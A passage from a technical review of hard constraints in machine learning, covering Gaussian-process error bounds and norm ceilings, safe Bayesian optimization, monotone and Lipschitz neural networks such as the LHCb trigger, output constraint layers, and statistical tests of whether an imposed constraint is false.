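The errors must average zero whatever the earlier errors were, and their tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Errors that average zero and never exceed 0.05 in size meet the tail condition with R = 0.05. With σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the pipe example has β = 6.1, so the 99% bound on the error at x = 1 is 3.6. This bound is useless because Γ = 1.5 already keeps every strength between −1.5 and 1.5 before any tests.

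The certain bound can therefore be much tighter than the 99% bound when data are scarce. A 2025 paper by Lahr and colleagues found the same in simulations with up to 1,000 measurements. As more data were added, however, the certain bounds eventually hardly improved, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking because independent errors tend to cancel. If the errors are biased or correlated, the probabilistic bound may be misleading.

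The 99% bound is so wide because it multiplies the whole posterior standard deviation by a factor that includes the noise. At x = 1, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lack of nearby tests, and the noise contributes very little. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) multiplies only the uncertainty from the lack of nearby tests by Γ and adds a separate term for the noise. The paper bounds the noise term on a fine grid and uses the continuity of the kernel to extend the bound to every input. In the pipe example, this formula reduces the 99% bound from 3.6 to about 1.1.

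The method also covers correlated errors and errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian. But if only the variance of the errors is known, the noise term grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of very slowly, so it is often too large to use. In simulations with one to three inputs and bounded noise, the new bound was always tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's. With few data, an earlier bound by Fiedler and colleagues was sometimes tighter than the new one, by up to 7.5%.

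Teutsch and colleagues also tested the bounds in a simulated controller that had to keep a system above a safety limit despite an unknown term in its dynamics. The controller acts only if it can find an input that is safe for every value of the unknown term within the error bound, so a tighter bound lets it act in more situations. With plenty of data, the new bound let it act in the most situations and at the lowest control cost. The experiment used Γ = 1, and the new bound, like the others, requires knowing Γ.

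### Can anyone know the ceiling?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can hardly ever derive Γ from what they know. They studied SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes a machine by trying settings on it. SafeOpt tries a setting only if the lower bound on the setting's performance is above a safety threshold. Safety has to hold from the first trial, so engineers cannot experiment beforehand to find a suitable Γ.

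They first found that programmers had avoided the problem by replacing β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function with a norm of 10. For the runs that used the formula, they set δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 failures.

| How SafeOpt set β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
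| Formula with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula therefore works if Γ is right and fails if Γ is much too low. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many ways to describe the norm, for example as an energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, and found none that lets engineers calculate Γ from what they realistically know. Methods based on sampled values of the function give lower limits on the norm, as the smoothest curve did for the pipe.

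Choosing a very large Γ doesn't solve the problem. The bounds may become so wide that SafeOpt can't certify any new setting as safe. Engineers also have no way to judge which values are large enough. And however large Γ is, the bounds require the function to belong to the kernel's RKHS, which it may not if the length-scale is wrong.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had proposed in 2022 that engineers give kernel methods geometric constraints instead, such as limits on slope. The 2024 paper applies this idea in an algorithm called LoSBO. The algorithm uses only a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise to determine which settings are safe, and uses the GP only to choose among those settings. A poor GP can therefore waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. In simulations, LoSBO was safe and found better settings than SafeOpt with the correct formula on several classes of functions.

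A Lipschitz constant is a weaker assumption than a norm ceiling. With the kernel of the pipe example, a norm of at most 1.5 keeps the slope from exceeding 1.5, but limiting the slope does not limit the norm. The Lipschitz bounds are therefore wider. For exact tests, a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 puts the strength at x = 1 between −0.5 and 2.1, compared with 0.25 to 1.46 for the norm ceiling.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant from data, however, requires trials, and those trials must already be safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations instead, and leave practitioners to judge each case. A slope limit has the advantage that an engineer can explain what it means for the machine and argue about whether it is true.

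Other work keeps the norm and estimates it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data as the algorithm runs, but still assumes that the function belongs to the RKHS. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) aims to overestimate the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. The earlier work gave a statistical guarantee only for the estimate. These methods remove the need to guess Γ, but they must replace the guess with some other assumption, because data alone cannot confirm an upper bound on the norm.

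The objection affects the controllers built on the bounds, though not the mathematics of the bounds. *KPC* (2020) uses kernel error bounds to give deterministic guarantees for predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead, applies the start of its plan and then plans again. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) gives a similar controller a guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability, in an example with a function whose norm was 2. The guarantee would transfer to a real machine only if someone could justify an upper bound on the norm of that machine's function.

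### Keeping a whole experiment safe

A GP can also provide a probability of danger without a norm ceiling, if users trust its prior. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) does this for active learning, where an algorithm picks the experiments it will learn the most from. The paper's main application is fuel injection in a combustion engine. Each experiment gradually moves the engine's speed and the fuel pump's control from one setting to another, and the fuel pressure must stay below a critical limit throughout.

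Let Z(t) be the GP's prediction of the safety margin at time t. The experiment is unsafe if Z(t) reaches zero at any time. The usual method draws many curves from the GP and counts how many reach zero. If the permitted probability of an unsafe experiment is 0.1%, a reliable count takes many thousands of curves, because almost none reach zero.

Tebbe and colleagues estimate the middle of a distribution instead of its tail. They first rescale the margin. If μ(t) is its mean, they define

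X(t) = (μ(t) − Z(t)) / μ(t)

which has mean zero and reaches 1 exactly when the margin reaches zero. This requires μ(t) to be positive throughout, but an experiment that fails this condition has at least a 50% chance of being unsafe, so they reject it immediately.

They then apply the Borell–TIS inequality, a theorem about the highest value that a zero-mean GP reaches. Let M be the median of the highest value of X, and let S be the largest standard deviation of X at any time. If M is at most 1, the theorem gives

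probability of an unsafe experiment ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − M)/S)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. If M = 0.3 and S = 0.2, the bound is 1 − Φ(3.5), or about 0.02%. Counting would find at most about one failure in 4,300 curves, but a few hundred curves are enough to estimate a median well.

The algorithm starts with 100 curves and keeps doubling the number until it can classify the experiment as safe or unsafe with a chosen confidence. A combined version also counts failures. It uses the inequality only to declare experiments safe, since an upper bound above the limit does not prove that an experiment is unsafe. In a one-dimensional test, the bound from the inequality was close to the probability estimated from a million curves.

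On a standard two-dimensional test function, the methods based on the inequality completed up to 6.5 times as many experiments as plain counting in the same time. The table shows the engine results for a permitted probability of 0.1%, averaged over ten runs of about 15 minutes each. "Correctly classified" is the share of possible settings that the final model correctly labels as safe or unsafe.

| Method | Experiments | Prediction error | Correctly classified | Unsafe measurements |
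|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed number of curves | 12.5 | 11.72 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Counting, adaptive number | 94.9 | 11.54 | 56% | 6.1 |
| Inequality | 131.1 | 11.07 | 61% | 7.8 |
| Combined | 134.3 | 10.92 | 62% | 10.8 |

The combined method completed almost 11 times as many experiments as fixed counting. Part of that gain is due to how slow fixed counting was, since it drew about 3.3 million curves for every check. Adaptive counting without the inequality achieved most of the speed gain, but its predictions improved less.

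The last column matters more for safety. If 0.1% of experiments were unsafe, 134 experiments would produce an average of about 0.13 unsafe measurements, but the combined method recorded an average of 10.8. Fixed counting had a similar rate. The theorem does not rule this out, because it bounds the probability under the GP model, and that bound may not hold for the engine if the model is inaccurate. According to the paper's checklist, the data are synthetic, so no real engine was at risk.

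The proof covers every moment of an experiment, but the algorithm estimates M and S only at a finite set of times. It can miss a brief rise in pressure between those times, much as a function can violate a constraint between virtual observation points.

### A controller that plans within limits

*Physics-informed Gaussian Processes as Linear Model Predictive Controller with Constraint Satisfaction*, by Tebbe, Besginow and Lange-Hegermann (November 2025), uses a GP to plan a machine's actions. The GP models the machine's state and control input jointly, and every path sampled from it obeys the machine's linear differential equation. The planner conditions the GP on the current state, treated as a nearly exact measurement, and on the target. The posterior describes paths that the machine could follow from its current state.

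Keeping the state and the input within limits is difficult. An earlier version treated each limit as a noisy measurement at the middle of the permitted range, which pulled the path towards the middle but did not enforce the limits. Passing the GP's output through a bounded function would enforce them, but the result would no longer satisfy the differential equation. The new version excludes all paths that leave the range and samples from the rest with the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method that López-Lopera and colleagues found fastest. The controller uses the average of the samples, which also satisfies the equation and the limits.

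Tebbe and colleagues also replaced the squared-exponential kernel with Matérn kernels, which allow the input to change more sharply. They reweighted the posterior to favour paths near the target, using a penalty that grows with the squared distance from it.

The first test of the planner used an unstable mass–spring system. All three models kept within the limits with the sampling step, and none did without it. Drawing 200 samples took less than a second. In the second test, a system had to move from 1 to 0 in two seconds while its limits changed. The table shows the average violation of the limits and the mean squared distance from the target, each before and after the sampling step.

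| Model | Violation of the limits | Control error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential kernel | 0.016 → 0 | 0.384 → 0.368 |
| Matérn kernel | 0.019 → 0 | 0.375 → 0.384 |
| Matérn kernel, cost reweighting | 0.594 → 0 | 0.131 → 0.337 |

The paper describes the loss of control performance as marginal, which is true of the first two models. The third model's error more than doubled, because its original low error came from a path that went far outside the limits. That model was still the most accurate of the three after sampling. Sampling took several minutes with the squared-exponential kernel, because hardly any path that smooth could stay within the limits.

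The paper proves that every path in the truncated distribution satisfies the differential equation and the limits, provided that the equation is known exactly and some path can meet all the limits. In practice the planner samples the paths on a grid of times, 0.02 seconds apart in the first test, so it enforces the limits only at those times. The sampler also starts from a path clipped to the limits, which may not satisfy the equation.

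The guarantee applies only to the plan. If a gust of wind pushes the machine off its planned path, or the equation is slightly wrong, the machine's real state can leave the permitted range. The proof also does not show that the next round of planning will find a path within the limits.

*Data-Driven Prediction and Control of Hammerstein-Wiener Systems with Implicit Gaussian Processes* (Yin and Müller, 2025) presents a method that needs less prior knowledge but gives a weaker guarantee. The controller handles machines with linear dynamics but unknown distortions in the actuator and the sensor, and learns all three parts from data. The method assumes that the sensor's reading always rises with the true value, and adds virtual points on the slope to the model as a soft constraint. The controller keeps the output within its limits with a chosen probability, but this probability is calculated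 from the learned GP, so the guarantee depends on the quality of that model, as in the engine experiments.

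## Neural networks with constraints built in

Builders can impose a hard constraint on a neural network by restricting its weights, checking it after training or correcting its output.

### Non-negative weights

Each layer of an ordinary network takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a fixed curve called an activation function. If every weight is zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any value in any later layer. The network is therefore monotone everywhere, including far from the data. If raising an input should lower the output, as with defect depth, the builder reverses that input's sign first. Inputs with no known direction can have weights of either sign in the first layer.

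This restriction can exclude more functions than the builder intends. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is convex, and non-negative weights preserve convexity from layer to layer, so a network with both can represent only convex functions. In the wall-thickness example, strength was 0, 0.6 and 1 at thicknesses of 0, 0.5 and 1. A convex curve through the first and last points is at most 0.5 in the middle, so any such network misses at least one of the three values by 0.05 or more, however many neurons it has.

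S-shaped activations remove this limit, but they make training harder, and because they level off at both ends, the network cannot follow a trend far beyond the data. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) proved in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, min(z, 0). ReLU alone also works if all the weights are zero or negative, because each layer then reverses the direction of change and pairs of reversals cancel out.

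A four-layer network may still need an impractical number of neurons. In *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) studied networks with step activations. They found monotone functions that unrestricted networks compute efficiently, but that networks with non-negative weights can approximate only if their size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Adding a slope

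Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and Mike Williams allow weights of either sign and limit the network's steepness instead. They introduced the method in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021). It starts with a network g whose output changes by at most λ per unit of each input, and adds a straight slope:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ

The sum is over the inputs in which f must not decrease. Raising one of these inputs by t lowers g by at most λt and raises the added term by exactly λt, so f cannot decrease.

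The slope of f in each of these inputs lies between 0 and 2λ, so the network also has a known Lipschitz constant. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain why the limit on g must apply to each input separately. If it instead limited how much g changes per unit of straight-line distance, f would still be monotone, but its slope in one input would limit its slopes in the others. With two monotone inputs, at least one slope would always be 0.29λ or more, so f could never be flat in both inputs at the same point.

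To limit how steep g can be, builders can cap the size of each weight in the first layer and the total size of the weights entering each later neuron. The product of these caps is λ. Because ReLU is flat for negative numbers, ReLU networks under these caps cannot represent some functions that stay within the limit, such as |x| when λ = 1. Nolte and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation that sorts numbers within small groups and so has no flat region. Under the same caps, GroupSort networks can approximate any function that stays within the steepness limit.

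### Selecting particle collisions

LHCb is an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each second, its software examines about 30 million bunch crossings, in which groups of protons pass through each other. It stores about 100,000 of these and permanently discards the rest. One of the main selection programs, the topological trigger, looks for particles that contain a beauty quark. These typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, and their decay products have high momentum at right angles to the beam.

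In a simplified version of the task, an unconstrained network learned to reject some particles that had travelled unusually far, because the simulated background included similar cases. Physicists want to keep such particles, because an undiscovered long-lived particle might look like this and could not be in the training data. In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) therefore made the score increase with several measures of momentum and with how clearly the decay products' paths miss the collision point. These measures make up four of the nine inputs for pairs of particles and seven of the 17 for groups of three. Each network has four hidden layers, with 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons.

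Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, set λ to 1.75 for pairs and 2.0 for groups of three. On a simulated decay absent from the training data, the trigger found about 80% of high-momentum signals even at half its planned output rate. Compared with an unconstrained network of the same size, the pair network kept more signals that decayed far from the collision and performed similarly elsewhere. It still missed more signals at the largest distances, where its unconstrained inputs can look more like background.

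The guarantee also does not cover a particle's lifetime, which the network never receives as an input. This matters to physicists who study how decays vary with time, because they need a selection that treats all long lifetimes alike. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, report that uneven selection became a problem when the average number of visible collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. The software then more often assigned a track to the wrong collision, which created false long-lived particles. In one simulated decay, the share of signals selected by the three-particle network fell by 2.2 percentage points per picosecond of lifetime beyond 4 picoseconds. A training penalty reduced this drop to about 0.7 points, so the best version combined hard constraints on the inputs with a soft constraint on lifetime.

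LHCb also uses Lipschitz limits without monotonicity to identify muons and electrons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks with about 500 parameters that take up 0.7% and 0.6% of the processing time in a standard test. The paper uses simulations to compare them with networks that are identical except that their limits are too loose to matter. When two muon detectors were out of place by 20 mm in opposite directions, the network with the tighter limit found 83% of muons, while the other found 75%. The two performed equally without a fault, and small faults barely affected either.

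A 20 mm displacement is far larger than LHCb expects, so the experiment shows a benefit only under extreme conditions. A tighter limit would protect better against large faults but would identify particles less well in normal operation. The guarantee also covers only the change in a particle's score. It doesn't cover the share of muons lost, which depends on how many have scores close to the threshold.

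### Certifying a network after training

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, train a ReLU network without restricting the signs of its weights. They penalize slopes in the wrong direction at random inputs during training, then search for the lowest slope anywhere in the input range. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone throughout the range. If not, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again.

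The search is possible because a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. At any input, each neuron is either on or off, and in a two-layer network the slope is a sum of fixed contributions from the neurons that are on. Take

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The slope of f is 0 below x = 0, 2 between 0 and 1, and 1 above that, so f never decreases despite its negative weight. The slope would be −1 if the second neuron were on while the first was off, but no value of x produces that combination. The check has to account for which combinations are possible, which makes it a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

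Checking that a network with 100 neurons in the first layer was monotone took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. A solver can stop early with a lower bound on the slope, which is enough to prove monotonicity if the bound is not negative. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time and require each pair to be monotone, which rules out some networks that are monotone only as a whole.

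Testing one input at a time can't replace the full check because it can miss violations that appear only when several inputs change together. Liu and colleagues used the penalty to train a network on the COMPAS data about rearrests. For one defendant, the score moved in the right direction when they varied each criminal-history count separately, but a particular combination of lower counts gave a higher score.

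The table compares the three methods on four datasets, with the number of parameters in brackets. The first three rows show accuracy, so higher is better, and the last shows prediction error. Liu and colleagues measured the first two methods, and Nolte and colleagues the third.

| Dataset | Monotone inputs | Non-negative weights | Certified after training | Added slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 of 13 | 67.3% (23,112) | 68.8% (23,112) | 69.3% (37) |
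| Loan defaults | 5 of 28 | 65.1% (8,502) | 65.2% (8,502) | 65.4% (753) |
| Chest X-rays | 2 of 4, plus an image | 64.7% (12,792) | 66.3% (12,792) | 70.0% (1,043) |
| Blog comments | 8 of 276 | 0.168 (8,492) | 0.158 (8,492) | 0.160 (2,225) |

The added slope did at least as well as certification on three of the four datasets, with far fewer parameters and no solver. The figures for non-negative weights date from 2020, before Sartor and colleagues' result on alternating activations. The network in the COMPAS row has 37 parameters and is barely a black box, so that row also fits Rudin's argument about tables of meaningful quantities.

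### Output ranges from two corners

Monotone networks can also be used to bound the output of a network that is not monotone. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds a network as the difference p(x) − q(x) of two increasing networks. If every input lies between a low and a high value, the output lies between p(low) − q(high) and p(high) − q(low). Computing these bounds takes two evaluations each of p and q, whatever the number of inputs.

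The bounds are always valid but can be loose. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| ranges from 0 to 1 when x is between 0 and 2. Writing it as p(x) − q(x) with p(x) = x and q(x) = 2 max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2, while using p(x) = min(x, 1) and q(x) = max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −1 and 1. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add the width of the bounds to the training error, so that the network learns a p and q that give tight bounds.

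They compared the method with CROWN and α-CROWN, two established tools that calculate bounds layer by layer. The test used eight-layer networks with one input.

| Method | Width beyond the sampled range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of monotone networks | 5.3% | 0.21 ms |
| CROWN | 26.4% | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 0.2% | 4,330 ms |

The advantage depends on the network's depth. With two layers, the new bounds were almost six times as wide as the sampled range, while those from another established method were only 8% wider than it. R², the share of variation explained, was at most 0.011 lower than in unconstrained networks. Penalizing the width of the bounds too strongly reduced accuracy more. In a simulation of water tanks, R² fell from 0.9999 with no penalty to 0.86 with the strongest. As Fingerhut and colleagues point out, the bounds apply to the network and not to the system it imitates.

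### Equations between outputs

Some rules link several outputs at the same input. In *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026) trained a network to predict eight properties of a simulated lithium-ion battery from its current, charge and temperature. Two equations connect the outputs. Kirchhoff's voltage law relates the battery's voltage to its components, and an energy balance makes the total heat equal to the sum of the reversible and irreversible heat.

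The network first predicts a mean and a variance for each output without using the equations. The method then treats each equation as a measurement of the difference between its two sides, with a measured value of zero and a Gaussian error of variance r. Suppose the network predicts a total heat of 10 and components of 3 and 5, each with a variance of 1, so the two sides differ by 2. If r = 0, the method changes the three means to 9.33, 3.67 and 5.67, which balance apart from rounding. If r = 1, it changes them to 9.5, 3.5 and 5.5, which still differ by 0.5.

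The equality is therefore exact only in the limit as r goes to zero. Marsh and colleagues instead learn r together with the network's weights, using variational inference, which approximates the posterior by a simpler distribution. Their constraint holds only within a learned tolerance, so it is not a hard constraint.

Even with r = 0, only the means would balance. Conditioning on the equation makes the three heats depend on one another, but the method keeps only their separate variances. In the example, these fall from 1 to 2/3. If the three heats were drawn independently from these distributions, the difference between the two sides of the equation would have a standard deviation of 1.41.

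In the battery test, the mean violation fell from 174.82 for an ordinary Bayesian network to 0.00088. Accuracy hardly changed. The average credible interval narrowed from 0.067 to 0.059, and the intervals covered 99% of the test values in both cases. The learned tolerances are harder to interpret. For the voltage law, the mean of log r fell from −2 in the prior to −11.21 in the posterior. For the energy balance, it moved only to −1.99, and the standard deviation stayed at 1. This second posterior is almost identical to the prior, so the data barely informed that tolerance, although Marsh and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to measurement noise and see it as evidence that the model can learn how much weight to give each equation.

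### Keeping outputs within limits

For inequalities, a final layer can move any forbidden output to a permitted one. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for any number of linear inequalities, whose coefficients can depend on the input. Suppose both outputs must be at most 1 and the network produces (2, 3). Enforcing only one limit gives (1, 3) or (2, 1), each of which still breaks the other limit. Enforcing both gives (1, 1), which is allowed. The layer tries every relevant combination of limits and picks the permitted candidate closest to the original output. It can also learn to slide a candidate along a limit if that improves the result.

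Zhao and colleagues prove that the final output meets every inequality if some output can meet them all. In their experiments, the layer produced no violations and reduced the mean squared error by 73.33% compared with a network that had only a training penalty. The drawback is the number of combinations, which rises from 210 for twenty inequalities on two outputs to more than a million for twenty inequalities on twenty outputs.

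*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex constraints without listing combinations. Its layer repeatedly adjusts the output towards the nearest permitted point. The output satisfies the equalities after any number of steps, but it satisfies the inequalities only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the steps continue. Grontas and colleagues used the layer to solve families of optimization problems, including route planning for several vehicles, and report that it improved training time and solution quality by orders of magnitude over earlier learned methods. *HardNet++* (2026) extends the iterative approach to nonlinear constraints, which it can satisfy to any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions.

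*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) proves that a network with its constraint layer can still approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) proves a similar result for a method that predicts distributions.

All these layers, like the output mappings used with GPs, act on one input at a time, so they cannot by themselves make the predicted strength fall as defect depth increases.

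### Images and text

A monotone constraint needs an input for which "more" has a fixed meaning, such as wall thickness, momentum, age or the number of past convictions. Pixel brightness doesn't qualify, because a brighter pixel in an X-ray could be part of a tumour, a rib or a printed label. Words have no natural order, and the numbers a language model assigns to them are arbitrary labels. A doctor may be sure that a larger tumour should never lower the predicted risk, but a builder can't attach that rule to an image model's inputs, because tumour size isn't one of them.

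In the chest X-ray data in the table, for example, the two monotone inputs are the patient's age and the number of follow-up examinations, and nothing constrains how the network uses the image.

A Lipschitz limit is easier to write for images, since it needs only a distance between inputs. But pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Moving a picture slightly to one side can change most of its pixels without changing what it shows. Text has the opposite problem, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

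One response is to learn meaningful features first and constrain only how the prediction depends on them. Liu and colleagues tried this with pictures of two handwritten digits. Their network reduced each picture to two numbers, and the probability of the first digit had to rise with one number and fall with the other. In their examples, erasing the pixels that most affected the first number made the picture look like the other digit, such as a 2 becoming something like a 7. Without the constraint, erasing the most important pixels made little visible difference.

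THI's *Validation by Design*, a German university project funded by Audi, proposes a similar division for automated driving. Deep learning finds interpretable features, which are then passed to a classifier that engineers can validate. Any guarantee covers only what happens after the features are extracted. If the first network underestimates the size of a tumour, a monotone second network will apply a correct rule to that underestimate.

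*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) imposes monotonicity on selected parts of language models and reports that this makes the models more robust. These parts process internal numbers that have no agreed meaning, so the constraint does not provide a rule about the models' input or output words.

Limiting a network's outputs doesn't require ordered inputs. A layer like Zhao and colleagues' could keep a steering angle within a fixed range whatever the camera shows. But if the permitted range depends on the distance to an obstacle, the system also needs that distance. If another neural network estimates the distance from the image, the steering limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

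## When the imposed constraint is false

A hard constraint keeps a model's predictions within limits whether or not the constraint is true. In the wall-thickness example, tests gave strengths of 0, 0.6 and 1 at thicknesses of 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the true strength at a thickness of 0.25 is 0.7. A monotone model can predict at most 0.6 there, and a concave one at most 0.4, so both must be wrong. The concave envelope, 0.3 to 0.4, is much narrower than the monotone one and further from the true strength. Yet the tests contradict neither constraint, because the measured strengths rise with thickness and the second rise is smaller than the first.

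This error is safe because the pipe is stronger than the models predict. If the true strength were 0.1, the test results could be the same, but an engineer who trusted concavity would approve the pipe for a load of 0.25 and it would burst. An upper bound on the RKHS norm that is too low can also make unsafe choices appear safe, as it did in the unsafe trials of the SafeOpt experiments.

### Narrow bounds from a false rule

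More data can make a false constraint harder to notice, because the envelope can narrow around wrong values before the data contradict the constraint. Suppose that someone also tests a pipe at x = 0.25, that any test may be off by up to 0.05, and that the readings, 0.7 at x = 0.25 and 0.6 at x = 0.5, happen to be exactly right. The strength must then be at least 0.65 at x = 0.25 and at most 0.65 at x = 0.5. A nondecreasing function can satisfy both conditions only if it equals 0.65 at both points, so the envelope shrinks to a single value that is wrong at both. A reading of 0.71 at x = 0.25 would have left no possible function and refuted the constraint.

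Economists who derive bounds from assumptions have the same problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes tests that reject a model when no parameter values are compatible with the data, but warns that a false model can produce confidence sets that are "spuriously small". *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) shows that two researchers can apply the same false model to the same data and get very tight bounds that disagree, if each uses different implications of the model. For example, with exact strength tests, an engineer who uses only the result at x = 0.25 would conclude from monotonicity that the strength at x = 0.4 is at least 0.7, while a colleague who uses only the result at x = 0.5 would conclude that it is at most 0.6.

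### Models that break

One reply is that constraints make a model easier to refute. An unconstrained GP gives some probability to every strength at x = 0.25, so no single test can contradict it. The concave model rules out any strength outside 0.3 to 0.4 at that point, so one accurate test could refute it. This answers DNV's complaint that opaque models are hard to falsify, but only if someone carries out the test.

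Agrell argues that a model should break when the data and the constraint conflict. In practice, the calculation fails numerically because almost no function satisfies both. Agrell prefers this to a model that keeps running, because the failure reveals a mistake in either the observations or the knowledge behind the constraint. Agrell adds that more principled ways to investigate a conflict would be better.

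Many constrained models do not break when the constraint is false. A constrained least-squares fit, or a neural network with non-negative weights, returns a function that satisfies the constraint, whatever the data. If a GP estimates its own noise variance, a conflict between the data and the constraint can raise the estimate, but a high estimate does not prove there is a conflict. In a one-dimensional test with 50 noisy observations, Agrell's constrained model estimated a noise variance of 0.053, although the true variance was 0.04 and the constraints were true. A model can also break when its constraint is true, as the ball cover did when the balls were too large.

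Agrell suggests two diagnostics. The first is the probability that the GP, fitted to the data without the constraint, satisfies it at every virtual point. A low value does not by itself show that the constraint is false. The constraints were true in both the robot-arm and pipeline studies, but this probability averaged about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ in the first, and its averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.26 in the second.

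The probability is so low partly because many conditions must hold at once. If the robot arm's 80 conditions were independent, a 38% chance of meeting each one would give a probability this low. The search also deliberately places virtual points where violations are likely. Two quicker ways of choosing the points gave averages about 170 and 480 times lower for the same arm and constraints.

Comparing the probability with its value before the data is more informative. Dividing the new value by the old one gives how many times more probable the constraint makes the data. In the first pipe example, where strength falls with defect depth, the probability that the slope at x = 1 is zero or negative rises from 50% to 77% after the two tests, so the data support the rule. But the probability that the slopes at x = 0, 1 and 2 are all zero or negative falls from 9% to 6%. The prior mean is zero and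 both measured strengths are positive, so the GP predicts a hump between them, with strength rising at x = 0. With so few tests, the comparison depends heavily on the prior.

The second diagnostic is the noise allowed on the virtual observations, which loosens the constraint. Agrell found that the data generally became less probable as this noise increased, except when the model was required to decrease but the true function increased. The pipe example shows why. Requiring a slope of zero or less at x = 1 makes the test results 1.53 times as probable as they are without a constraint. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to 1.21. Requiring a positive slope instead gives 0.47 without noise and 0.79 with it, so loosening the false constraint makes the data more probable. However, this diagnostic also depends on the prior. With all three virtual points, dropping the true rule would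 make the data more probable.

### Formal tests

Statisticians have developed tests of whether a constraint holds, with known error rates. Yagi, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Shape constrained kernel-weighted least squares*, test whether a function is both monotone and concave, properties economists expect of a factory's output as it uses more labour and capital. They fit the data with and without the constraints and measure how much worse the constrained fit is.

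Some gap will appear by chance, so the test estimates how large a chance gap could be. It repeatedly flips the signs of the errors from the unconstrained fit at random and redoes both fits on the result, which is pure noise around a flat line. Of the cases in which the constraints are true, a flat line is the hardest, because even slight noise makes it appear to violate them. If fewer than 5% of these artificial gaps are as large as the real one, the test rejects the constraints at the 5% level.

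The table shows how often the test rejected the constraints in 500 simulations of each case. In both false cases, the function is increasing but not concave. The noise has the stated standard deviation at x = 0 and twice that at x = 1.

| Observations | Noise | Flat line (constraints true) | x² (false) | S-shaped curve (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
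| 300 | 0.1 | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 0.2 | 6.6% | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 5.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

With 100 observations and the higher noise, the test missed about half of the false constraints, even with only one input. Agrell's pipeline models had at most 50 tests for five inputs. In the wall-thickness example, a monotone and concave curve passes through all three results, so comparing the two fits would show no gap.

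Other tests improve on particular points. *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) guarantees the false-alarm rate at the actual sample size, not only in the limit of unlimited data. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (2012) covers several inputs. *Nonparametric Bayesian testing for monotonicity* (Scott, Shively and Walker, 2013) compares monotone with non-monotone functions. One of its methods lets the user set the prior probability of monotonicity directly, whereas in Agrell's first diagnostic that probability depends on the kernel and the number of virtual points.

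Small local violations remain hard to detect. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) includes a function that falls steadily except for a small bump in the middle, and predicts that the bump will be hard to detect with few data. No test on noisy data can prove that a function is monotone, because every monotone function is almost identical to some functions that are not. Passing a test means only that the test did not find a violation in the data.

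### What more data can correct

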